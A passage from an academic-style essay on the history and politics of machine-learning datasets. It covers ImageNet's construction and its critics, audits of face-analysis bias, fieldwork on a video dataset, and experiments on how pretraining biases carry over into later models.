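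That conclusion is too strong. By their own definition, the belief is that more data will make scientific instruments more accurate, so the data are still a means to accuracy. ImageNet's makers also had evidence for this belief. When Deng and colleagues limited one recognition method to 100 pictures per category, it did worse than with the full set. They also threw away most of the pictures they had collected. If they had wanted quantity for its own sake, they could have kept them all, as the makers of TinyImages had done with 80 million small, unchecked pictures.

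The criticism applies better to the lesson others later drew from ImageNet's success. More pictures improved object recognition, but they won't necessarily fix every fault in a system. Denton and colleagues describe a dispute in 2020 over a program that turned images of Barack Obama into pictures of a white man. Yann LeCun blamed the training data, while Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google, pointed to broader criticisms of how people build and use such systems. Denton and colleagues argue that if a lack of data is the whole problem, only the companies that already have the most data and computing power can fix it. ImageNet's makers could fairly reply that they were writing about recognising dogs and vehicles and didn't claim that more data would fix every fault.

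### What a picture shows

According to Denton and colleagues, the makers also assumed that a picture's meaning is self-evident. The 2009 paper hardly discusses how a noun relates to the pictures filed under it. It describes image search as 10% accurate and says that workers "verify" the results, which implies that there is a fact about what each picture shows and that the worker only has to confirm it. The workers had to work quickly and had few rules for interpreting the pictures.

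Denton and colleagues find the same view of vision in Li's talks. Li often mentioned that young children can recognise thousands of kinds of object without being taught. In a 2012 talk she described an experiment in which people could say what was in a picture after seeing it for a fraction of a second. She showed one student's description and remarked, to laughter, that the student was "not special". Denton and colleagues read this as implying that everyone sees in the same way, whatever their experience.

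Denton and colleagues contrast this with what the dataset contains. In ImageNet, "bikini" is associated with women and "sports" with men, lobsters appear as dinner, and trout appear as trophies held by the people who caught them. These examples come from Nicolas Malevé and from Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane. Denton and colleagues say the collection largely reflects "a white, Western, male gaze". The examples illustrate this claim but don't establish how far it holds, because Denton and colleagues do not count how common such pictures are.

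The makers could answer that object recognition has a narrower purpose. The task is to say whether there is a trout in the picture, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about what the picture means. A search for walruses that returns something else is inaccurate in the ordinary sense of the word. Li and Krishna (2022) defend the choice of problem in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, arguing that much of the field's progress came from concentrating on a few critical problems, with object recognition as the leading example. Li also did not equate recognising objects with understanding a scene. The 2017 talk ends with plans for programs that could explain why the people in a photograph are laughing.

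The makers were also less naive about categories than their critics suggest. Deng and colleagues write that whether a picture can illustrate a concept is "much more complex than one would expect at first." They give "two-year-old horse" as a difficult example, and when annotators could not reach a majority on any picture for a category, they took this as a sign that the category was hard to illustrate.

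Workers checked each picture separately, and a photograph of an angler holding up a trout does contain a trout, so a category could consist entirely of such photographs and still pass every vote. A program trained on it might learn to recognise the angler as much as the fish, and still do well on a test set drawn from the same source. ImageNet's makers did try to measure variety by averaging all the pictures in a category and checking the file size of the result. Varied pictures average out to a grey blur, which takes up less space. But a small file mainly reflects variety in shapes and positions, and is little evidence that any of the pictures show the fish in a river.

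### Whether it matters who does the labelling

Denton and colleagues argue that ImageNet's makers treated their workers as interchangeable because they assumed that everyone sees in the same way. Li called Mechanical Turk a "godsend", but the team's publications do not give the workers' names, their earnings or the countries most of them came from. The team chose among students, algorithms and online workers largely on cost, speed and quality, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

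The most striking evidence is a slide from 2010 with the question "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" and a cartoon of a tired prisoner with a ball and chain. Li answered with survey figures from Panos Ipeirotis of New York University. Most workers on the platform did such tasks on top of a full-time job, and most earned less than $100 a week from them. Another slide placed a chart of the American economy in 2008 and 2009 beside a statement that ImageNet had hired more than 25,000 workers in that time. Denton and colleagues think this was a joke, which seems right, but the survey was a serious answer. It was not a very good one, because it covered the platform's workers in general and not what ImageNet paid.

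The voting system is stronger evidence than the joke. It scored each picture by the number of yes and no votes, regardless of who cast them, so a breeder's vote on a picture of a Burmese cat counted the same as anyone else's.

A vote can work even when people see images differently, as long as they are right more often than not and do not all make the same mistakes. This is reasonable to assume for cats but riskier for breeds of cat, where most people may confuse the same two. The makers knew this, and Deng and colleagues planned to bring in experts for difficult categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, which the makers published later, also reported evidence that viewers are not interchangeable. Two people trained themselves on the thousand categories and took the test, and their results differed widely. The better of the two had a top-5 error of 5.1%, somewhat lower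 than the 6.8% of GoogLeNet, a successor to AlexNet.

The makers had a good reason to use Mechanical Turk, since the alternative was 19 years of work. They could also point out that the platform hides workers' identities, so they could hardly have thanked them by name. Li and Deng did thank the workers as a group at the end of the 2017 talk, where a line for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers" appears below a list of named contributors, friends and advisers.

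Denton and colleagues praise the makers for documenting the project more fully than many others in the field. Much of their evidence, including the prisoner slide, comes from material that Li's team chose to publish, so a less open team would have been harder to criticise. But the team never disclosed what it paid, and the platform's anonymity does not explain that omission, since the team knew the figure.

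## The argument for studying the history and politics of datasets

ImageNet was a test case for a larger proposal. Denton and colleagues want researchers to write histories of the datasets that machine learning relies on, with attention to who had the power to decide what went into them. They outlined this programme in their 2020 workshop paper and applied it to ImageNet the following year. Neither paper sets out the reasoning step by step, but it comes down to six claims:

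1. People who make a dataset make choices that could have gone otherwise.
2. Those choices shape the models that learn from the dataset, and the field's idea of progress.
3. Routine use hides the choices.
4. Hidden choices go unchallenged.
5. Adding data, or rebalancing it to represent more groups of people, leaves the choices in place.
6. Historical study can make the choices visible and open to change.

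It is easy to show that dataset makers make choices, but much harder to show that writing a history of those choices changes anything.

### Choices and their effects

*Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) gives a small example of how much a dataset's makers have to decide. JAFFE is a set of photographs from 1998 in which ten Japanese women make facial expressions, and researchers use it to train programs that recognise emotions. Its makers sorted the pictures into happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear, anger and neutral, which required them to assume that emotions come in these kinds and that a face reliably shows what a person feels. The women were posing in a laboratory, so a picture labelled "anger" shows somebody imitating anger. Other makers could have chosen different categories or photographed people who were actually angry.

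Hanna and colleagues extend this point from single datasets to the whole field, writing that AI's reliance on huge amounts of data is "contingent and accidental". This broader claim is more doubtful. In the late 1980s, two decades before ImageNet, speech recognition researchers turned to statistical models that learn from recordings. If two subfields took a similar route, it is less likely to have been an accident, although both held contests at the time, which may have pushed them in the same direction.

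To show that these choices have consequences, Hanna and colleagues begin with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber car in March 2018 while walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected something six seconds before the crash, but the software switched between labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and never recognised a pedestrian about to cross the car's path. Federal investigators found that the software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Hanna and colleagues point out that if a test set contains few jaywalkers, a good score on it is a poor guide to how the car will behave around them. The reasoning is sound, but the crash is an illustration and not really evidence, because they do not show what Uber's test sets contained and the investigators' finding concerns the design of the software.

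Crawford and Paglen built a more direct demonstration, a program called ImageNet Roulette that they trained only on ImageNet's categories of people. Anyone could upload a photograph, and the program looked for a face and returned a label. According to Hanna and colleagues, it gave a Guardian journalist an ethnic slur, and it gave Jamal Jordan, a video editor at the New York Times, a string of racial labels that included "blackamoor", whichever picture Jordan uploaded.

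This shows that a model can only output the labels it was trained on. It does not by itself show that other systems had learned ImageNet's offensive labels, since most researchers trained on the contest subset, which left those categories out. It also has no bearing on the field's idea of progress, which depends on what researchers decide to work on.

### Whether routine use hides the choices

Researchers openly dispute how datasets are made, which is a problem for the claim that routine use hides how they were made. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), which Denton and Hanna co-wrote, surveys a large body of published criticism of how the field collects and uses data. ImageNet's makers have also taken part in the discussion. Crawford and Paglen, for instance, thank Olga Russakovsky among the people who gave them feedback or discussed the issues with them.

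Some of this criticism has had results. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2022) notes that the makers of TinyImages withdrew the dataset after Birhane and Vinay Prabhu published a critique.

But the criticism came late. TinyImages dates from 2008, and its makers withdrew it in 2020. ImageNet's labels for people had been on a public website for ten years when Crawford and Paglen wrote about them. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane under "snob". Crawford and Paglen say the categories seldom came up at technical conferences because people used ImageNet to recognise objects.

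A choice can be hidden because the makers never published it, as with what ImageNet's labellers earned. Better documentation would fix that, but it would do much less about the insulting labels, which were always public but hardly anyone had a reason to look at. Denton and colleagues partly blame incentives in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*. The field rewards new algorithms, and reviewers tend to think less of a paper that only presents a dataset, so researchers have little to gain from examining one closely.

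Both datasets also fit the claim that hidden choices go unchallenged, since each drew little criticism for years until somebody published its contents. ImageNet's makers removed about half of their pictures of people five days after ImageNet Roulette appeared, but they may well have begun to act before the public embarrassment. Crawford and Paglen report that the pictures of people had already stopped loading on ImageNet's website in January 2019, eight months before their essay, with a notice about maintenance.

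It is hard to conclude more than this from a few well-known cases. A survey of ImageNet's users could establish how many know where its categories came from, but Denton and colleagues did not conduct one.

### The audit of face analysis programs

When a system fails for some group of people, engineers often conclude that the training data contained too few of them, and collect more. Denton and colleagues accept that collecting more data plays "a non-trivial role" in making systems fairer. But they object to treating it as the whole remedy, because this attitude, which they call a "logic of accumulation", assumes that a large and varied enough dataset will have no bias.

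*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides some of the best evidence on what happens when companies try to fix such a failure. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies received the results in December 2017, and the study, *Gender Shades*, became public two months later.

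In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three companies' programs again and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates on the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
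| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

At the three companies in the first audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points.

The poor results of the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, suggest that public criticism led the other companies to improve, but nobody had tested the newcomers in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The companies did not have the test photographs, although the first study contained enough information for someone to rebuild the set and tune a program to it. IBM and Microsoft implied that they had improved by using better training data, but gave no details.

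If so, more data fixed a large part of a real problem in well under a year. It did not change the decision to classify every face as one of two genders from a photograph, and the audit itself used the same two categories. The improvement also may not extend to other tasks. In 2019 NIST, the agency that had earlier judged the speech contests, tested 189 programs that check whether two pictures show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

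The claim that adding data leaves the original choices in place therefore holds for the task and its categories. Adding data can still help, and Denton and colleagues do not deny this.

The way companies collect the extra data can also do harm. IBM responded to criticism of its programs with a dataset called Diversity in Faces, for which it took nearly a million photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. IBM's researchers recorded facial symmetry and skull shape as well as skin colour, and Crawford and Paglen compare this to nineteenth-century attempts to rank races by measuring heads. The dataset again allowed only two genders. Denton and colleagues worry particularly about collecting more data from groups that are already under heavy surveillance, which they call a form of "predatory inclusion".

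### The exchange between LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued over the same question in 2020. A program for sharpening pixelated faces had produced white faces from pictures of Barack Obama and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the data. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that AI systems cause harm and worsen racial inequality, and that improving them requires more than better data collection. In a conference tutorial that June, she said, "Fairness is not just about datasets, and it's not just about math."

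Hanna and colleagues side with Gebru and disclose that Hanna and Denton belonged to Gebru's team. They describe LeCun's position in one sentence, without quoting him.

Part of the disagreement between LeCun and Gebru arises because they were addressing different questions. LeCun was explaining why this program whitened faces, and one could test his explanation by retraining the program on a more varied set of faces. Gebru was talking about what people should do about systems that cause harm. Her point would hold even if the retrained program worked perfectly, because the police can use an accurate face recognition system to watch people who don't want to be watched.

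Events that month partly support this. During the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon said it would stop police from using its program for at least a year. The companies were deciding whether to sell a product and to whom, and a better dataset would not have settled those questions.

Denton and colleagues argue that blaming the data alone would leave large companies as the only ones equipped to criticise or fix these systems. The face audits show that outsiders can criticise them too. Raji and Buolamwini needed a test set and access to the products, which the companies were selling to anyone. But only the companies could retrain the programs to fix them.

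### Genealogy and archaeology

Denton and colleagues propose genealogy, the kind of history they tried out on ImageNet, for studying choices that more data does not address. They take the method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who developed it from Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887).

Histories of technology often describe steady progress, with each invention preparing the way for the next. Genealogists look for accidents, conflicts and unintended results. They also study how an arrangement creates roles and limits what the people in them can do. On Mechanical Turk, for example, a "requester" designs the task and sets the payment, and a worker can accept or decline the task. Genealogists are less interested in the private motives of the dataset's makers than in the position they held and the reasons it allowed them to give.

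Denton and colleagues depart from Foucault by giving the method an explicit moral purpose. They want it to lead to technical standards for making datasets, which others could then dispute.

Crawford and Paglen call their project an "archeology of datasets". They examine the assumptions in each layer of a dataset, from the overall classification to the individual categories and then the labelled pictures. ImageNet's classification listed adult bodies as either male or female. It had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how a person looks. A picture of a young woman lying on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac".

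That last picture shows how the two methods differ. An archaeologist in Crawford and Paglen's sense asks what someone would have to believe for the label to make sense, in this case that a tendency to steal shows in a person's appearance. A genealogist asks how the label got there. The word was in WordNet, Li's team wanted pictures for as many nouns as possible, a search engine supplied the photograph, and enough paid workers clicked on it. Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking whether the category belonged in a collection of pictures.

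Denton and colleagues think archaeology is crucial but insufficient. They describe Crawford and Paglen as promising that people could remove the bias from a dataset's labels once its hidden assumptions were exposed. This is not quite fair, because Crawford and Paglen write that there is no easy technical fix and that deleting offensive terms would not be one. They also go well beyond the labels. They compare UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces that its makers sorted into five races, to the racial registers of apartheid South Africa. Officials there classified people by appearance and repute, and sometimes reclassified them several times.

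The ImageNet study is also closer to archaeology than its title suggests. In 2020 Denton and colleagues proposed interviewing people who had made or worked on important datasets. For the 2021 article they instead inferred the makers' assumptions from published texts and talks, much as Crawford and Paglen inferred them from the labels. Foucault's genealogical method also calls for a record of how people resisted, and the study has none from the people who labelled the images.

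Denton and colleagues say they left out texts by labellers because there were few of them and because the study concentrated on texts that carried weight as the work of machine learning researchers. They also treat the absence as a finding, arguing that the makers' silence about the workers is "structural". This reasonably explains why the study quotes no labellers, but not why nobody tried to interview any of the 49,000. The platform's anonymity would have made them hard to trace, but Denton and colleagues do not mention trying. The study is therefore good evidence of how the makers spoke about the work, but not of what the work was like.

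### Transparency and contestability

Denton and colleagues regard transparency as necessary but not enough. Their 2020 paper cites Mulligan and colleagues, who argued that showing people the inside of a system is a Pyrrhic victory if they have no realistic way of changing it. Denton and colleagues want contestability, the practical ability of people to challenge and change how a system or dataset is made.

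Crawford and Paglen mention a case from library science that shows the difference. The Library of Congress used to file books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes", a heading that was publicly visible in the catalogue. The Library changed it in 1972, after a long campaign by the American Library Association's Task Force on Gay Liberation. The campaigners had standing in the profession, and an institution had the authority to revise the scheme.

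Transparency can even hurt the people it is supposed to help. Denton and colleagues warn that openness about data should not become an excuse for putting vulnerable people in a "visibility trap", which exposes them more without giving them more power.

It is less clear what contestability would look like for a dataset such as ImageNet. A person who found their holiday photograph in it would need to know whom to write to, and the recipient would need a reason to act. In their 2021 article, Denton and colleagues want to point out moments during design, collection, and later storage and maintenance when makers could stop and reconsider. They do not describe a procedure, and they say they are not offering comprehensive solutions. They also ask for datasets to come with a clear statement of their purpose and how the makers collected and classified the contents.

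Hanna and colleagues add that a genealogist of datasets should ask whether the people in the pictures know they are there and can opt out, and whether the workers received fair pay and recognition. These are good questions, but answering them provides only transparency. The dataset's makers still decide what to do unless someone else gains the power to act on the answers.

### Whether a history can change a dataset

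A doubtful origin does not by itself make a dataset bad. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy, and rejecting a dataset for that reason would be a similar mistake. Denton and colleagues compare datasets to HeLa cells, a line of cancer cells that came from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who died in 1951 and had neither known of nor consented to their use. This wronged Lacks, but it did not make the experiments on the cells inaccurate, and scientists still use the cells. A dataset could also be made with full consent and good wages and still be useless for measuring anything.

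A dataset's history can matter in more than one way. Sometimes people object to the origin itself, as when a company takes people's photographs without asking. Showing that this happened then settles much of the matter, whether or not scores on the dataset are meaningful. In other cases the origin is a clue to a technical fault. MNIST's makers, for example, could mix the two groups of writers only because they knew who had written the older NIST digits. Such a clue still needs checking. Most of ImageNet's labellers were unfamiliar with cat breeds, which is a reason to look for mistakes in those labels but doesn't show that there are any.

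Denton and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say in the 2021 article that they want to show what ImageNet's makers assumed so that researchers can think about the limits of those assumptions. Questioning ImageNet's legitimacy as something to study and use is not their main aim, and they describe their criticism as a contribution to better standards.

The harder objection is that histories of datasets have not led to changes in them so far. ImageNet's makers acted within days of an app that insulted its users. TinyImages' makers acted after Prabhu and Birhane examined its contents. The face analysis companies improved their programs after auditors published error rates next to the companies' names. In each case, critics showed people a bad result and did not need to explain how it came about.

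Denton and colleagues could reply that these changes were shallow. They call the removal of ImageNet's pictures of people "commendable" but say that nobody has yet looked closely at the deeper assumptions, such as the idea that each noun corresponds to something one can see. They could also say that a history is meant to influence how people build the next dataset, which takes longer and is harder to observe. Both replies are plausible, but neither is evidence that a history has influenced how a dataset was built. It seems that historical study can explain why a fault arose and suggest where to look for others, but that fixes have so far depended on public pressure.

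Historians also need the datasets to survive. Crawford and Paglen had mixed feelings when Microsoft took down a collection of about ten million photographs of 100,000 people in 2019. Other people had already downloaded it many times, and the removal would make it harder for researchers to trace a fault in a later system back to those pictures.

### What became of the research programme

Denton and colleagues ended their 2020 proposal with four research questions. They asked how dataset makers describe and justify their decisions, what histories benchmark datasets have, how some become authoritative, and how people collect and label data today.

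Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) compared makers' own descriptions of a range of computer vision datasets, looking for the values behind them. According to Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* (2025), they found that makers tend to value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality (acknowledging the standpoint from which one judges), and work on models over work on data. The way ImageNet's makers chose labellers and counted their votes fits this quite well.

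All three researchers also co-wrote the 2020 proposal, so the study is not an independent check on it. Like other studies of published papers, it can also miss what the papers left out. Dataset makers who took great care over their workers might not have mentioned it in a short conference paper, because reviewers were not looking for it.

The group attempted its own history of a benchmark in its study of ImageNet, and others have done similar work on less famous datasets. Engdahl describes Florian Jaton's research on a cancer immunotherapy benchmark, which found that later research can reopen assumptions that earlier scientists had built into the data. This finding is more hopeful than the account in which hidden choices go unchallenged, though in medicine the people who know enough to object are often the ones using the data.

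Denton and colleagues proposed studying citations, institutional networks and research practice to find out how a benchmark becomes authoritative. They suspected a bandwagon effect like the one Joan Fujimura described in cancer research, where scientists took up molecular biology for reasons other than its usefulness against the disease. Testing this idea requires counts of who uses which datasets, which a close reading of one dataset cannot provide.

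### Watching a dataset being made

To answer the question about current practice, Denton and colleagues wanted researchers to spend time inside computer science laboratories in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal. They argued that much of the negotiation behind a dataset leaves no written record. Isak Engdahl, a sociologist at Lund University, did this kind of fieldwork and cites their call to bring people back in. Engdahl conducted 36 interviews, spent a month in an American university laboratory, and followed one dataset project online for 14 months.

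The project was a collection of videos of everyday life, filmed from the participants' point of view. A large technology company and several universities built it as a benchmark for programs that would, for example, recognise what somebody is doing with their hands. About 15 local groups recruited nearly a thousand people in different countries to wear cameras while they cooked, did carpentry or played games.

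They first had to decide what counts as everyday life, and took their answer from an American government survey of how people spend their time. The survey had some oddities, such as classing cooking breakfast as a household activity and not as childcare. The resulting list did not always suit participants in other countries, so the staff negotiated. A researcher whom Engdahl calls Jane asked people what they normally did and suggested matching items. When somebody mentioned an activity missing from the list, such as rock climbing, Jane asked them to film it anyway. Jane also tried to avoid collecting too many hours of cycling footage.

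Staff showed participants what a good recording looked like and told them to keep tattoos out of sight if possible, to protect their identity. In one location, a team member delivered the camera to the participant's home, helped set it up, and waited outside in a car until filming ended. One participant admitted to "performance anxiety".

Workers at two companies in the Global South then described the videos in about four million short sentences, almost 30 years of work for one person. A typical sentence was "#C is slicing an apple", where "#C" stands for the person wearing the camera. The instructions covered actions and objects, but not what the person was feeling or trying to achieve.

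The makers presented the footage as unscripted and captured "in the wild". Engdahl's *Agreements 'in the wild'* (2024) asks whether such carefully curated data can be wild. The question is fair, since the list, the instructions and the time limits all affected what people filmed. But the makers meant something narrower. In computer vision, "in the wild" usually means pictures from ordinary places with uneven lighting, not from a studio, and most of these fit that description. Jane also tried not to make people film things they would not normally do. Even with a researcher waiting outside, a video of someone cooking dinner in their own kitchen is quite different from one of an actor on a set.

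Engdahl's evidence that dataset makers make choices, and could have chosen differently, is stronger than anything in the ImageNet study, because Engdahl followed the makers' meetings and discussions as well as reading what they published. A different survey would have produced a different list, and therefore different videos.

Engdahl's account also bears on whether those choices disappear from view. The makers ran a contest on the dataset, and about a hundred entrants have since appeared on its leaderboards. Engdahl thinks this kind of use makes it harder to understand what a dataset contains. But outside scientists also reported many errors, and the makers made corrections. The dataset was therefore open to challenge, but only modestly, since the challengers were researchers holding it to standards the field already accepted. Nobody seems to have questioned whether an American survey was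 a good guide to daily life elsewhere.

The people who wrote the four million sentences are again missing. For this part of the research, Engdahl interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine learning practitioners, and had short extracts from interviews the makers had recorded with the people who wore the cameras. Engdahl does cite a 2020 study of data workers in companies by Milagros Miceli and colleagues. It found that instructions came from the top and that managers changed the datasets as they went along, which left the workers out of decisions about the data they were labelling.

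## How source data carry over into later systems

The choices made in building a dataset matter well beyond its first users if later systems inherit them. Experiments on image and text datasets now show much of what carries over and what can remove it.

An early dataset can enter later work by four routes:

- Weights: researchers train a model on the dataset and publish its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other people then start from these weights instead of from random numbers.
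- Categories: the makers of a new dataset copy the old one's list of categories.
- Filters: developers treat the old dataset as a standard of quality and keep new material that resembles it.
- Shared sources: the makers of a new dataset collect from the same place as their predecessors, and so inherit its gaps.

Copied categories are the easiest to trace because the names match. ImageNet, TinyImages and the later ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models of objects, all took their nouns from WordNet. ImageNet and TinyImages, the two picture collections, also inherited its offensive nouns. Paullada and colleagues report that Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane examined several image datasets built on ImageNet's scheme and found pornographic pictures used without the consent of the women in them. The other routes are harder to trace because nobody can see a dataset by looking at a model's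 weights.

### Telling datasets apart

A dataset can leave a recognisable trace only if it differs from other datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 image datasets to identify which dataset a picture came from, then tried it on 300 new pictures from each. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

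Some of this was to be expected, because some datasets focused on landscapes and others on single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier still named the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between datasets. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, for example, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

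These differences affected how well models worked on other datasets. Models trained to find pictures containing cars scored an average of 53.4% on new pictures from their own dataset and 27.5% on pictures from the others. The drop ranged from 7% for PASCAL VOC to 73% for Caltech-101. A model trained on ImageNet to find people scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet, mainly because two of them were very easy.

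Researchers responded by building much larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three of these: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from around the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures found through a public archive of web pages). A neural network trained on a million pictures from each collection identified a picture's source 84.7% of the time; guessing would score 33.3%. Twenty researchers who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked averaged 45.4%.

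Liu and He divided a single collection at random into three parts to show that memorising pictures could not explain this result. A network could memorise which picture belonged to which part, but with new pictures it did no better than chance. They also repeated the original experiment with blurred, noisy and shrunken pictures, in case the network was relying on technical traces such as file compression. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 68.4%. They concluded that the network had learned something about what the pictures show.

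Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The collections differ in the typical size of their pictures, and a network needs every picture at the same size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing leaves faint patterns that depend on the picture's original size. To see whether networks use these patterns, Saleknia and Sabokrou made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three networks trained to identify which collection a picture came from assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Shrinking all the real pictures to 112 pixels and enlarging them again, which disturbs the patterns, reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

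Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing what it shows and that is fairly insensitive to resizing. A program sorted these lists into three groups without being given the source of any picture. The groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time, and Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that earlier work greatly exaggerated the differences in content.

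The resizing experiments are convincing, but the sorting test is less so. A program that sorts pictures into three groups will divide them along the largest differences, perhaps between people and products, and can miss a smaller but consistent difference between collections. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 features, it identified the correct collection 66.9% of the time, though part of that may still come from resizing. The modern collections are distinguishable, but probably less so in content than the figure of 84.7% suggests. The distinction between content and resizing matters here because a resizing pattern can reveal where a picture came from without making a model treat anybody differently.

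### Starting from ImageNet's weights

Soon after 2012, researchers found that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other tasks. A hospital with a few thousand scans, for instance, could take such a network and continue training it on the scans. The initial training on ImageNet is called pretraining, and the later training on the scans is called fine-tuning. Developers can fine-tune only the last layer of the network, which takes little computation, or adjust all the layers.

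Fine-tuning usually replaces the old list of categories, so a model pretrained on ImageNet will not then label a patient a "kleptomaniac". But the pictures in the old categories have already shaped the model's weights. Luccioni and Crawford found that only one of 65 pretrained models in a popular library had used the 2021 version of ImageNet, from which the makers had removed most categories of people. Twenty of the models were newer than that version.

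In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) examined the weights of two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, that had trained on images from the ImageNet contest without labels. Any stereotypes the models learned must therefore have come from the images and not from WordNet's vocabulary.

The test copies one that psychologists use on people. A model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures it treats as alike get similar lists. To test for a link between men and careers, Steed and Caliskan collected pictures of men, women, offices and families. For each picture w of a person, they calculated:

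s(w) = average similarity of w to the career pictures − average similarity of w to the family pictures

The effect size is then the difference between the two groups, divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s

A positive d means that the model places men closer to careers and women closer to families. It was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. Both models also associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons. At least one model showed a significant association in 8 of the 15 tests.

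The count of eight includes a test of whether the models associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and two versions of the weapons test. Steed and Caliskan accepted results that chance would produce up to one time in ten, but all eight meet the stricter, more usual threshold of one in twenty in at least one model. Neither model significantly associated white people with pleasantness more than Black people, but this test had only six pictures of each group. The study did not compare these models with one trained on other pictures, so it cannot show that the associations are specific to ImageNet. Steed and Caliskan assume that ImageNet portrays people much as the rest of the web does.

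### Whether fine-tuning removes the traces

A model's associations matter less if fine-tuning erases them. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a simple example why it may not. Take a linear classifier that converts the weighted sum of an example's features (w·x, for weights w and features x) into a probability, σ(w·x). If the correct answer y is 0 or 1, each training step changes the weights in proportion to:

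(σ(w·x) − y) × x

If a feature is zero in every new example, training on those examples doesn't change its weight, so the classifier keeps what it learned about that feature in pretraining. Large networks are more complicated, but Salman and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in them.

Researchers added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures before pretraining a network on the dataset. They then fine-tuned the network on other datasets that had no yellow squares. Adding a square to a test picture still made the resulting models more likely to misclassify it. The effect persisted, though more weakly, when they adjusted all the layers during fine-tuning.

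The more telling experiment, by Salman and colleagues, used associations that ImageNet really contains instead of artificially added yellow squares. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify a round yellow shape as a tennis ball and a criss-cross pattern as a chain-link fence. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories that include neither tennis balls nor fences. Adding a yellow circle or a fence pattern to the pictures skewed the network's answers. It did not skew those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, so the sensitivity must have come from ImageNet.

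Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained one network to classify celebrities as men or women, and three others on attributes such as wearing a hat. Then they fine-tuned all four to recognise 11 further attributes, with 1,024 pictures for each, and compared how often the models wrongly reported an attribute in women and in men. Starting from the gender classifier led to a larger gap than starting from the others for four attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven.

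The inherited gap shrank with more fine-tuning data. When Wang and Russakovsky trained models to recognize bags under the eyes, the choice of starting network stopped mattering at about 4,096 pictures. Changing the mix of pictures also helped. In one case, modestly changing the correlation between gender and the attribute cut the gap almost in half without reducing the model's accuracy.

These results are compatible because nothing in the CIFAR-10 pictures would lead training to change what the network had learned about tennis balls. Wang and Russakovsky's pictures, however, included both men and women, so training could correct the association directly. Salman and colleagues also found that scattering yellow squares at random through the new data removed the square's effect if they adjusted every layer, but only partly if they adjusted just the last one. Similarly, when they trained only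 the last layer of a face classifier on equal numbers of young and old men and women, the classifier still tended to label men as old.

Later training can therefore remove an inherited association, but mainly when the new data contradict it and there are enough of them. These conditions are hard to meet in practice, because developers use pretrained weights when they have little data, and they can't easily correct an association they don't know about.

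Pretraining can also reduce a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measures how much image classifiers rely on where things appear in a picture. Fine-tuned models relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch on the same data. The size of the pretraining dataset does not seem to be the reason, because models trained on more data did not rely on position any less.

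### Common Crawl and the web text that models learn from

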